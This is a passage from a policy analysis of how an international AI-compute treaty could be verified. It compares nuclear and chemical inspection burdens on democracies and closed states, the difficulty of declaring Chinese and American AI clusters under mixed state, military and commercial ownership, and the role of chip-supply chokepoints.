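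The American chemical industry, by contrast, helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied the Senate to approve it. It also had secrets to protect, but the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and American companies did not want to lose those sales. This suggests that AI companies' attitude to inspectors would depend partly on what they stood to gain. A treaty that gave its members easier access to chips or foreign markets might win more support from the companies than one that only limited their work.

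### European law

European privacy law would affect access logs and staff interviews, which involve personal data, more than chip counts, which involve almost none. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts sending such data outside the European Union, including to international organisations. A treaty could provide a legal basis for transfers, but judges might still find its safeguards inadequate. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough.

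Trade-secret law is less of an obstacle. The EU's 2016 directive punishes people who obtain or disclose secrets unlawfully, but it allows disclosure to public authorities when the law requires it. Companies would probably object more to an inspector who later passed the information to a foreign competitor than to the inspection itself.

The EU already lets regulators inspect AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including models that foreign companies offer in Europe. It can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The evaluators can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets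 confidential.

These powers show that a democracy can require much more from private companies than a chip count. But the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not provide for visits to count chips. The act also exempts military AI and research and development before a model's release, so it would not cover a secret training run for a security service. Companies may also accept European officials more readily than inspectors who include citizens of a rival power. An AI treaty would therefore need its own European law, even if that law borrowed some of the act's procedures.

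### Whether the law makes democracies carry more

Dodge and Hochberg are right that American courts would make companies obey a treaty, but the same courts would also protect those companies from inspectors. An American laboratory could refuse entry, make the government get a warrant, and sue if its secrets leaked. A Chinese laboratory would have little chance of stopping an inspection that the Communist Party had approved. China does have laws that restrict access, such as the Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids companies to give data to foreign courts or police without official approval. But the government decides whether to give that approval. Legal limits therefore leave American companies with a lighter burden than Chinese ones when it comes to the exposure of secrets.

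This protection would cause delay and suspicion. If each owner had a 5 per cent chance of refusing consent, the probability of at least one refusal in 50 inspections a year would be 92 per cent. Most refusals would end in a routine warrant. But Chinese officials might not believe that Washington lacked the power to order a company to admit inspectors, especially if a case went on for months. Congress could limit both problems by setting short deadlines for judges and letting inspectors seal equipment while they wait.

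A closed state could admit inspectors or shut them out faster than an open one. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, and no Russian company or court could object. American courts are better able to keep inspections going when a private company resists than when a president does. A president can refuse a chemical inspection on his own judgement, and in 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran even though inspectors were reporting that Iran complied. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask whether an American commitment would survive the next election.

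Exceptions could hurt an open state more than warrants do. If the United States insisted on a national security exception, China would demand the same one. A leak or a lawsuit is more likely in the United States, so an exception written to protect American secrets could end up hiding more in China.

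## Which countries existing inspectorates inspect most

Two international agencies already inspect industry in both open and closed countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. If verification burdens open societies more in practice, inspectors should be spending more time there than in closed societies with similar industries.

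### Nuclear inspections

The IAEA normally restricts its figures for individual countries, but *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (IAEA, 2019) has become public. The agency measures its effort in inspector days (one inspector at a facility for one day). The costs below cover only the agency's spending from its regular budget and exclude the host's costs.

| Country | Facilities | Inspections | Inspector days | Cost (€ million) | Inspector days per facility |
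|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 125 | 311 | 1,375 | 18.6 | 11 |
| Iran | 21 | 385 | 989 | 17.0 | 47 |
| Canada | 34 | 240 | 837 | 12.4 | 25 |
| Germany | 67 | 182 | 346 | 6.8 | 5 |

In absolute terms, the IAEA devoted most of its effort to open countries. Nine of the ten countries on which it spent the most were electoral democracies: Japan, Canada, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine, Brazil, Argentina, the Netherlands and India. These nine accounted for 48 per cent of the spending that the agency could assign to a country. Iran, the only closed state among the ten, accounted for 14 per cent.

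Spending per facility shows the opposite pattern. The IAEA spent about €812,000 per facility in Iran, €364,000 in Canada, €149,000 in Japan and €102,000 in Germany. The Iranian figure excludes the extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal, which cost €5.1 million. With that included, the agency spent more in total on Iran than on Japan, which had six times as many facilities.

A power reactor needs less checking than an enrichment plant, which can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the contrast remains among enrichment plants alone. Iran's three plants took an average of 201 inspector days each, while five plants in countries that had satisfied the agency took an average of 67 each. Canada's figure is probably high because its reactors take on new fuel while they are running, so inspectors cannot wait for a shutdown to count the fuel.

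### How countries earn lighter inspection

A country can reduce its inspections by convincing the IAEA that it is hiding nothing. It first accepts the wider access of the Additional Protocol. The agency then checks the country's statements against inspection results and other sources, visits more sites where necessary, and follows up on inconsistencies. This closer scrutiny usually lasts several years. If the agency finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

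The country then becomes eligible for integrated safeguards, a lighter set of checks. At a power station, for example, inspectors may check the spent fuel once a year instead of every three months. In 2018 a power reactor in a country under integrated safeguards took about 5 inspector days, compared with 13 in countries without an Additional Protocol. Reactor design explains part of the gap, since some of the reactors in countries without the protocol are refuelled while running, as Canada's are.

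Regressions on the agency's annual totals from 1980 to 2022 also suggest that integrated safeguards reduce inspection work. Each additional country under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer inspector days a year, after controlling for the amount of nuclear material, the number and type of facilities, the number of countries with an Additional Protocol, and other factors.

Integrated safeguards plausibly reduce inspector days, but the estimated saving of 176 days per country is too large to be typical, because only ten countries had more than 176 inspector days in 2018. Across the 67 countries then under integrated safeguards, it would add up to almost 12,000 days a year, when the agency worked about 6,700 in total. The estimate is probably too large because the regressions have only 43 annual observations and many of the variables rose together. Countries must accept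 the Additional Protocol before they can have integrated safeguards, and the protocol is associated with an increase of similar size. When the regressions use the number of inspections as the outcome instead of inspector days, integrated safeguards have a clear effect only if most of the other explanatory variables are left out.

Non-democracies can also qualify for lighter inspection. The 2018 list of qualifying states included Cuba, Vietnam, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's 13 facilities took 7.5 inspector days each, fewer than Japan's. Brazil and Argentina, both democracies, could not qualify because they had not accepted the Additional Protocol. South Korea qualified despite its secret plutonium and enrichment experiments, and its facilities took only 5 inspector days each.

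Openness probably helps a country qualify for the broader conclusion, because the IAEA can check its statements against more public sources. If so, fewer visits later offset part of the apparent burden on open societies in the first few years. The number of countries that have qualified is growing slowly. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 with the broader conclusion and 63 that have the protocol but are still waiting for the conclusion, compared with 70 and 59 in 2018. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, about as many as in 2018.

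### The exempt nuclear powers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and does not require them to accept inspections. All five have volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, and the IAEA selects a few of these.

| Country | Facilities offered | Facilities selected | Inspections in 2018 | Inspector days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 292 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 3 | 39 | 188 |
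| China | 25 | 3 | 7 | 61 |
| Russia | 22 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| France | 17 | 3 | 19 | 123 |

The five nuclear-weapon states together accounted for 397 inspector days, 6 per cent of the world total and less than half of Canada's. The exemption covers both open and closed states, and it affects how much a state is inspected far more than its openness does. Inspectors are much less likely to visit an enrichment plant in the United States or Russia than one in Germany.

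Within this privileged group, however, governments were largely free to choose their own burden, and the open states took on more. The United States, Britain and France offered 370 facilities for inspection, while China and Russia offered 47. The three democracies also sent the agency about 484,000 reports of changes in their nuclear stocks, against 1,011 from China and none from Russia. Most of the democracies' reports came from Britain and France, which had to keep such accounts anyway because they then belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear authority.

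Open states also paid for more of the work. In 2018 the United States gave €20.4 million of the €30 million in voluntary contributions to nuclear verification. Russia gave €0.3 million, and China is not among the named donors.

An AI treaty could not copy the nuclear exemption, because the United States and China are the states that would most need inspecting. If each could choose which data centres to open to inspectors, inspections would verify very little.

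### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member, including the great powers, to declare its relevant chemical plants, and the OPCW chooses which of those above certain sizes to inspect. It made 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to its annual report, OPCW (2025). There were 5,072 inspectable facilities in 80 countries, so most are rarely inspected. At the 2024 rate, a plant in the largest and least sensitive category would be inspected about once in 32 years, and a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals once every five or six years.

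China has received the most industry inspections, 475 by April 2023, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023). It also has by far the most inspectable sites, 1,390, or about 28 per cent of the world total, but has received only about 11 per cent of all industry inspections since the convention began. The pandemic explains some of the gap in recent years but not all of it, since China received 28 of the 241 industry inspections, or 12 per cent, in 2016.

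India, a democracy with fewer declared plants, received 24 inspections in the same year. *Verification*, a page from India's national authority for the convention, lists a total of 393 inspections by the end of November 2024. India's chemical industry is therefore inspected more for its size than China's.

The regional figures show the same pattern. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) compares each region's share of industry inspections with its share of inspectable sites.

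| Region | Share of inspections | Share of inspectable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 46% | 58% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 41% | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | 7% | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 5% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% |

A site in the Western group was about 1.6 times as likely to receive an inspection as a site in Asia. Of all the inspection counts, this one gives the unequal-burden claim its best support, but the support is weak. The OPCW does not break the figures down by country, so they cannot show how the United States or Germany compares with China. Japan, South Korea and India are all in the Asian group. The convention also tells the OPCW to spread its random inspections fairly across regions, which means that a country with very many plants gets fewer visits per plant. China benefits from this because its industry is large, and an equally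 large democracy would benefit too. (The American warrant rules affect how an inspection proceeds, not which plant the OPCW picks.)

The difference is also small in practice. In 2017 roughly 6 per cent of Western sites and 4 per cent of Asian ones received a visit.

By the end of 2017, the OPCW had spent 82 per cent of its inspector days on chemical weapons and the places where states made, stored or destroyed them. Inspectors stayed at destruction plants for as long as the plants operated. The countries that declared chemical weapons included the United States, India and Albania as well as Russia, Libya and Syria. Whatever a country's form of government, its past weapons programme brought in far more inspectors than its chemical industry did.

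Suspicion can also lead to more inspections. In 2017 the OPCW spent 1,627 inspector days on Syria, whose weapons declaration it did not consider complete. That was about half of what it spent on inspecting industry in 48 countries. However, an inspection does not always imply suspicion of the host. Nearly a quarter of the 621 inspections China had received by April 2023 concerned weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned there in 1945.

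### Equal numbers at Votkinsk and in Utah

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to make the burden exactly equal in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and checked every truck that left in case it carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules.

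Both sides had the same inspection rights, but these were more useful to the Americans for checking compliance. Votkinsk was still making a permitted missile that looked much like the banned SS-20, so American inspectors had to check which of the two was leaving the plant. The Utah plant had made motors for the Pershing II, the American missile that the treaty banned, but the United States had no similar missile in production, so Soviet inspectors had less to check.

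The burdens on the hosts differed as well. The Soviet government had to let foreigners live in a region it had kept closed to them. The American government gave up little secrecy of that kind, but it had to admit Soviet officials to the premises of a private company that also made motors for other missiles. Each side had thirty inspectors, so counting them would not reveal these differences. Counting visits would reveal just as little about the burdens of an AI treaty that allowed ten a year to American data centres and ten to Chinese ones.

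### What treaty texts show

The Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of arms-control agreements that several groups have used to compare verification rules. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 by combining six features: the number of verification mechanisms, how much access inspectors get, how independent they are, whether inspections happen automatically, the provisions on satellites and similar means, and how much of a weapon's life cycle the agreement covers.

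| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons) | 58.7 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.8 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty of 1987 | 53.7 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.8 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with large exceptions such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry. In the American–Soviet treaties, both sides had the motive and ability to demand strict checks from each other. This explanation fits the first three agreements in the table but not the fourth, the Iran deal, which put inspectors only in Iran and still scored higher than almost every other agreement. Strict verification can evidently come from pressure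 on one suspected state as well as from a balance between equals.

The scores also depend on weights that the researchers chose, and they describe a whole treaty rather than the burden on each party. A second coding, of 128 agreements from the same database, addresses burden more directly by recording access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the work of reporting and complying). Access and burden rise almost together across the agreements, while recourse lags behind. States that accept strict inspection thus tend to take on more work without a matching ability to challenge the findings.

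This coding shows that a mechanism exists but not which countries it applies to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild by this measure, although it requires inspections of some members and exempts five others. India refused to join partly because it considered that division discriminatory.

Verification terms also vary with the number of parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of the cases they coded from two-party treaties, while an international body supplies the inspectors in nearly half the cases from treaties with many members. All seven bans on concealment in their data, and all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and similar monitoring, come from two-party treaties. These commitments constrain a closed state more, because it has more to conceal. An AI treaty that began as a deal between the United States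 and China could more easily include them than one negotiated among a hundred governments.

### What predicts inspection

How much a country is inspected depends first on its treaty status, which is why inspectors spent 346 days in Germany and 6 in Russia, even though Russia has a much larger nuclear industry. Among countries that have to accept inspections, the totals depend mostly on the size and type of the industry. Japan is near the top mainly because it has so many nuclear facilities. Suspicion then raises the number of inspections at each site, and seems to have roughly tripled the inspector days at enrichment plants.

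Regime type explains little beyond these three factors, although this is a poor test. China and Russia, the closed states with the largest nuclear industries, are exempt. North Korea admits no inspectors, though the IAEA still spent €1.5 million in 2018 on monitoring it from a distance. Iran is the only closed state with a large inspection load, and it was also the state the agency had most reason to doubt. Nobody can separate the effects of dictatorship and suspicion from a single case, but Kazakhstan's light inspection load suggests that suspicion matters more.

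Routine inspections also mainly cover what a state has declared. A government can spare a plant these visits by not declaring it, so honest states may look more burdened simply because they have declared more. The inspection counts cannot rule out this part of the unequal-burden claim. A high count in one year also does not guarantee access in the next. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspections in Iran stopped completely, the agency's director general told its board that September (IAEA, 2025). He also told the board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November. But in June 2026 the European Union noted that the agency still could not verify Iran's highly enriched uranium, and blamed Iran's lack of cooperation.

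The United States would most likely receive the most AI inspection visits, because it has the most data centres. China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI computing, so it would receive 11 of every 100 visits if they were allocated by capacity. If inspectors spent three times as long on each unit of Chinese capacity, as they did at Iranian enrichment plants, China's share would rise to 27 per cent. Inspectors would still visit American companies more in total, but they would visit each Chinese data centre more often.

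## Declaring AI computing when state, army and industry are merged

Inspectors check what they find against what a government has declared, so a declaration has to be precise enough for them to disprove it if it is false. Writing one that precise is harder when a province has paid for a cluster, a state company runs it, and both private and military customers use it.

Declarations under published draft treaties would mostly cover hardware. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give each government 120 days to submit a register of its clusters and require updates at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the types, quantities and serial numbers of its chips, and the connections between them, but not its owner or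 customers. Operators might separately have to declare what their chips are doing.

A 2023 US executive order also asked companies for the location and total computing power of each large cluster, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2024). To carry out the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that added questions about who owned and held the weights of powerful models. The rule would have covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, while the draft treaty starts at sixteen H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

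The reference case requires each government to name the owners, in addition to what the draft treaty's register requires. Like the draft treaty, it requires governments to report training runs above a certain size before the runs start.

### From owner to purpose

Suppose a Chinese province pays for a cluster of 10,000 chips. A state telecom company runs it, a private AI laboratory rents most of it, and a contractor uses the rest for the army. Each part has a real counterpart. A district government in Xiamen developed its main AI computing centre with the local branch of China Mobile, according to China Services Info's *Xiamen's Siming Intelligent Computing Center joins national network* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that a China Telecom subsidiary runs at least four data centres in Xinjiang. The subsidiary's customers include a paramilitary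 organisation and bodies with military or intelligence roles.

An AI data centre may have several owners at once. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) traced 318 organisations that owned, ran or supplied technology to 207 Chinese AI data centres: 228 companies, 77 government bodies and 13 universities or research institutes. Legal ownership can also hide who is in control. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that the speech-technology company iFlytek sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, to iFlytek executives in 2021.

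Ownership hardly affects China's national total while the chips are in China. It matters more for data centres abroad. Strider and SCSP also found a Chinese-owned AI data centre in Jakarta and plans for another in the Philippines. A treaty based on territory would make the host countries responsible for declaring these, and they might not have joined. The American proposal covered the foreign branches of US companies. Unless negotiators choose one rule, a cluster could appear in two declarations or in none.

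Naming the **operator** would usually be easier. State telecom companies run many of the centres, and China Mobile alone has twelve large ones of one type, according to MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*. But China is also building a national platform that can send jobs to centres run by different companies. If the platform assigns a cluster's jobs, whoever manages the platform is arguably an operator too.

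The **site** is easy to declare and fairly easy to check from above, but one site is not always one cluster. The draft treaty counts chips together if they share a building, work on the same job, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. The American proposal set its limit at 300 gigabits a second. China's backbone network already has thousands of 400-gigabit ports, according to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. Either definition, read literally, might therefore count distant data centres as one cluster, even though training across such distances is difficult.

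The number of chips declared should not depend on who owns them, but Chinese officials usually publish computing power rather than chip counts. That figure roughly doubles if they measure it in 16-bit rather than 32-bit arithmetic. Strider and SCSP counted more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second) at Chinese AI data centres, compared with an official target of 105 exaflops for 2025. Much of the gap came from unfinished centres and from sources that did not state the type of arithmetic. A list of installed chips with serial numbers would avoid both problems.

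The users are much harder to list. The laboratory could let a partner use its share, and the army's contractor might appear only as a software company. Frequent updates would be of limited help because military AI projects can be short. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* notes that the Chinese army's published requests for AI products often allow only three to six months for the work. A three-month job could start just after one 90-day update and be almost over by the next.

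Even a truthful statement of purpose may reveal little. One of iFlytek Digital's army contracts was for a system that processes and translates speech, the kind of system its former parent company sells to civilians. The reference case avoids part of this problem because it concerns the size of a training run, whatever the model is for. But the operator could still describe a large training run as ordinary customer work. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that some state-funded Chinese centres use only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. If the example cluster had 10,000 H100s and three-quarters were idle, the idle chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 within three weeks without displacing any customers.

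### What military–civil fusion has achieved

Military–civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and infrastructure. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods, mainly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his plans for the army. The aim now is to let the army draw on the whole economy and to make its traditional suppliers compete with civilian firms.

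China's 2017 plan for AI called for military-civil fusion in every field and told civilian and military bodies to build and share research resources. If officials had fully carried this out, the distinction between an army computing cluster and a civilian one might be meaningless. Chinese leaders have used the term less in public in recent years, but McFaul and colleagues think the leaders' goals have not changed.

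Procurement records give some idea of how far fusion has gone. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese army awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state companies or research institutions did. But state companies won larger contracts, worth about $747,000 on average against $170,000, and received $243 million in total, compared with $101 million for the companies without declared state ties.

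This looks more like a market that civilian firms have entered than a merger of army and industry, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fusion policy caused those firms to enter. The sums are also small. The notices that gave a value came to $535.5 million, which would buy about 17,000 H100s at the 2025 price, and much of the money went on drones, software and other products. However, the notices exclude classified contracts, which probably include the army's largest computing projects.

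Evidence about the data centres themselves is weaker. Strider and SCSP checked their 318 organisations and the parent companies, 856 in all, and found that 88 (about 10 per cent) had links to the army, the arms industry or bodies under US sanctions. A link could be as slight as registration as an army supplier, so it does not show that the army uses a particular cluster. Strider sells intelligence on Chinese organisations, and SCSP campaigns for American leadership in AI, so both have reasons to stress the danger. A few centres do advertise for military work. The Chengdu centre, which two state companies set up with Huawei, serves general customers but also offers "smart military" products, including help with drone development.

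By the same loose standard, the largest American cloud companies have military links as well.

### The American counterpart

Since December 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Some of this computing runs in classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centres that a company operates for secret government work. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and other high-performance computing for the US government. This would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its secret and top-secret regions and a third region for sensitive but unclassified work. That is more than twice the combined capacity of the three Chinese sites for which Epoch AI lists a figure.

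The owner and operator of such a region are obvious. The address and the number of chips would be the easiest fields to fill in for the Chinese example, but they are the ones the US government would most want to leave blank. China presumably has secret army clusters that raise the same difficulty, so the mixed ownership of its commercial centres is an additional problem.

There can also be several companies between American military users and the computers running their AI. The AI company Anthropic supplied its model Claude to Palantir, a military contractor, which used it in a platform for managing missions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The operator of a data centre running Claude for Palantir might know only that it had a commercial customer.

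American companies can refuse military work in a way that Chinese companies probably cannot. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge ruled that the government could not impose "sweeping penalties" on the company mainly for criticising its views (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

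The victory was incomplete because an appeals court had refused in April to suspend a separate designation (*Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, Washington Examiner, 2026). A week after the August ruling, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still a designated risk (*Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

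The case is good evidence that an American AI company and the state are separate, and it put details of a military programme on the public record. A company willing to fight the Pentagon over weapons might also refuse to help it hide a cluster. But the dispute was about how the military could use a model. The August ruling was based on the government's motive for punishing the company and did not establish a right to reveal secret computing to foreigners. The government could also give such work to a more willing company. A Chinese negotiator might notice above all that the Pentagon wanted the same model civilians use, with as few restrictions as possible.

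### Why mixed technologies rarely get treaties

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) offer a general explanation of why this mixing matters. Almost every technology has civilian and military uses, so they ask two narrower questions about each one.

How hard it is to verify a treaty on a dual-use technology depends partly on how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. This in turn depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they put it and how fast they can convert it. If the uses look alike, the treaty needs more intrusive monitoring. Verification also depends on how widely armies and the economy use the technology, because inspectors looking at something widespread can learn about many activities the treaty does not cover. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widespread therefore needs inspections that reveal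 too much for governments to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

They tested the idea on 24 military technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave 29 episodes.

| Military use | Spread | Episodes | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites | Agreements in both |
| Easy to distinguish | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspection or none |
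| Hard to distinguish | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in three |
| Hard to distinguish | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no working verification |

The history of space weapons illustrates the theory. In 1978 and 1979 the superpowers discussed a ban on weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The talks failed, as did two later attempts. Yet the same governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, so hostility alone cannot explain the failure.

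Missiles were once just as hard to verify. By 1962 American satellites had found the main Soviet space-launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missiles. This overlap was one reason the missile freeze proposed in 1964 failed. By the early 1970s missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites, so the Americans no longer demanded inspections. Coe and Vaynman credited better satellites for this change. The newer explanation gives more weight to what governments chose to build and where they put it. If it is right, both China's fusion policy and the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models make an AI treaty harder to verify.

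Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The difference between a military system and a civilian one may be hidden in the code, and governments will not show rivals code that they use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how countries behave instead of what they possess, but admit that these would reveal a violation only after the damage was done.

The researchers' prediction applies better to military AI than to the reference case. They left out technologies that serve only as components of weapons, giving microprocessors as an example, so none of the 29 episodes resembles a limit on AI chips. The evidence is also limited because only five episodes fall in the dead zone and the researchers classified the technologies themselves.

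More importantly, a rule that covers every large cluster does not require inspectors to distinguish military from civilian computing. They only need to find each cluster and count its chips, so in this respect large clusters are more like warships than cyber weapons. Inspections would still threaten other secrets because the chips have so many uses, but governments have often managed this risk by limiting what inspectors see. The rule on training runs remains harder to check. If negotiators exempted military computing, inspectors would again have to separate it from civilian work, which would put the treaty back in the dead zone.

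### One order to every operator

Central control might make China's declaration easier to compile. The central government could order every province, state company and private laboratory to report its chips, and few would dare to object. The US government would need a new law to do the same and might face lawsuits.

China already has part of the system it would need to declare its AI computing. By the end of March 2026, a national platform had connected about 72 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, says the platform monitors 1,129 facilities. A screen at a laboratory in Shenzhen shows real-time data from ten major groups of data centres (China Daily, 2026). The United States has no comparable system. RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* describes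 a reported plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centres over five years, under which state telecom companies may also run more of China's capacity.

This control is only partial. The unconnected 28 per cent amounts to roughly 500,000 H100s. The platform can assign work to only about 110 exaflops, or 8 per cent of the capacity connected to it. In Shanghai, the city's own platform managed about a sixth of local AI capacity in January, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026). One purpose of the national network is to sell spare capacity, so a company that needs all its chips has little reason to join unless the government forces it to.

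Local officials may also mislead Beijing. After the central government launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry. The cheating fell only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials in a province that had paid for an AI centre and promoted it as a source of growth would have a similar motive to protect it.

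*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators independent enough to stop training runs and revoke licences. Critics reply that China has no such regulators, because every agency answers to the Communist Party and may have to give way when a project becomes a national priority. The same group of Chinese agencies also promotes, regulates and owns AI computing. Six bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the office that regulates the internet and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, issued the 2023 plan for expanding the country's computing, the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*.

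The criticism is right about China, but it does not rule out every treaty. China's nuclear regulators sit under Party-led ministries and still work with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They most need technical competence and enough authority over local officials. This precedent is limited, because the agency inspects only the few facilities China has volunteered. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It does not depend on independent regulators either, because international inspectors would accompany the domestic authorities as they located and counted chips.

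That arrangement would help Beijing catch a dishonest province. It would do much less to expose a cluster that Beijing itself wanted to leave out, because a government that can order everyone to report can also order a few operators to stay silent. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, concedes that monitoring the domestic count may not be enough if a government sets out to undermine it. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because they expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips.

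Even a declaration that was 99 per cent complete could omit enough chips for a violation. China's total AI capacity in March was equivalent to about 1.9 million H100s, and 1 per cent of that is about 19,000, almost twice as many as in the example cluster. The American total is larger, so the same percentage would be more chips.

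## Whether control of the chip supply makes up for secrecy

A government that wants to hide a cluster first has to obtain the chips. The United States and its partners make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. They could add up the chips a closed state receives and compare the total with what it declares. However tightly the state controlled its press and officials, this comparison would put an upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, though it would not show where the cluster was.

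Scher and colleagues would begin with several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors, and might have international inspectors check only a sample. They expect the records to give some assurance even about classified projects, because those projects have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that tracking chips from owner to owner could also work where a state had spread them over many small sites. Satellites would probably miss such sites.

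### Who controls production

Koopmanschap and Barten identify several stages of production that a handful of companies dominate. The last column of the table draws on a September 2026 study of Huawei by Epoch AI.

| Stage | Dominant companies | Home countries | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | Unlikely to have its own until after 2030 |
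| Making advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT is expanding from very low output |
| Joining processors and memory in one package | TSMC | Taiwan | Huawei needs larger packages to offset weaker processors |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei's best chip does about half the arithmetic of an H100 |

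No government could keep track of the chip supply alone. The United States applies its export rules to many foreign-made chips, but Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies hold much of the information.

Chips have also gotten through these chokepoints. When analysts took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, they found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI believes that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025.

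Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a frontier chip factory is too large and complex to keep secret today. If the parties to a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, a hidden cluster could contain only chips made before the treaty began, so the parties would need to count the existing chips accurately only once, at the start. But tracking every new chip would require access to factories in China as well as elsewhere. Until China granted that access, outsiders would have to estimate Chinese output.

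### The account

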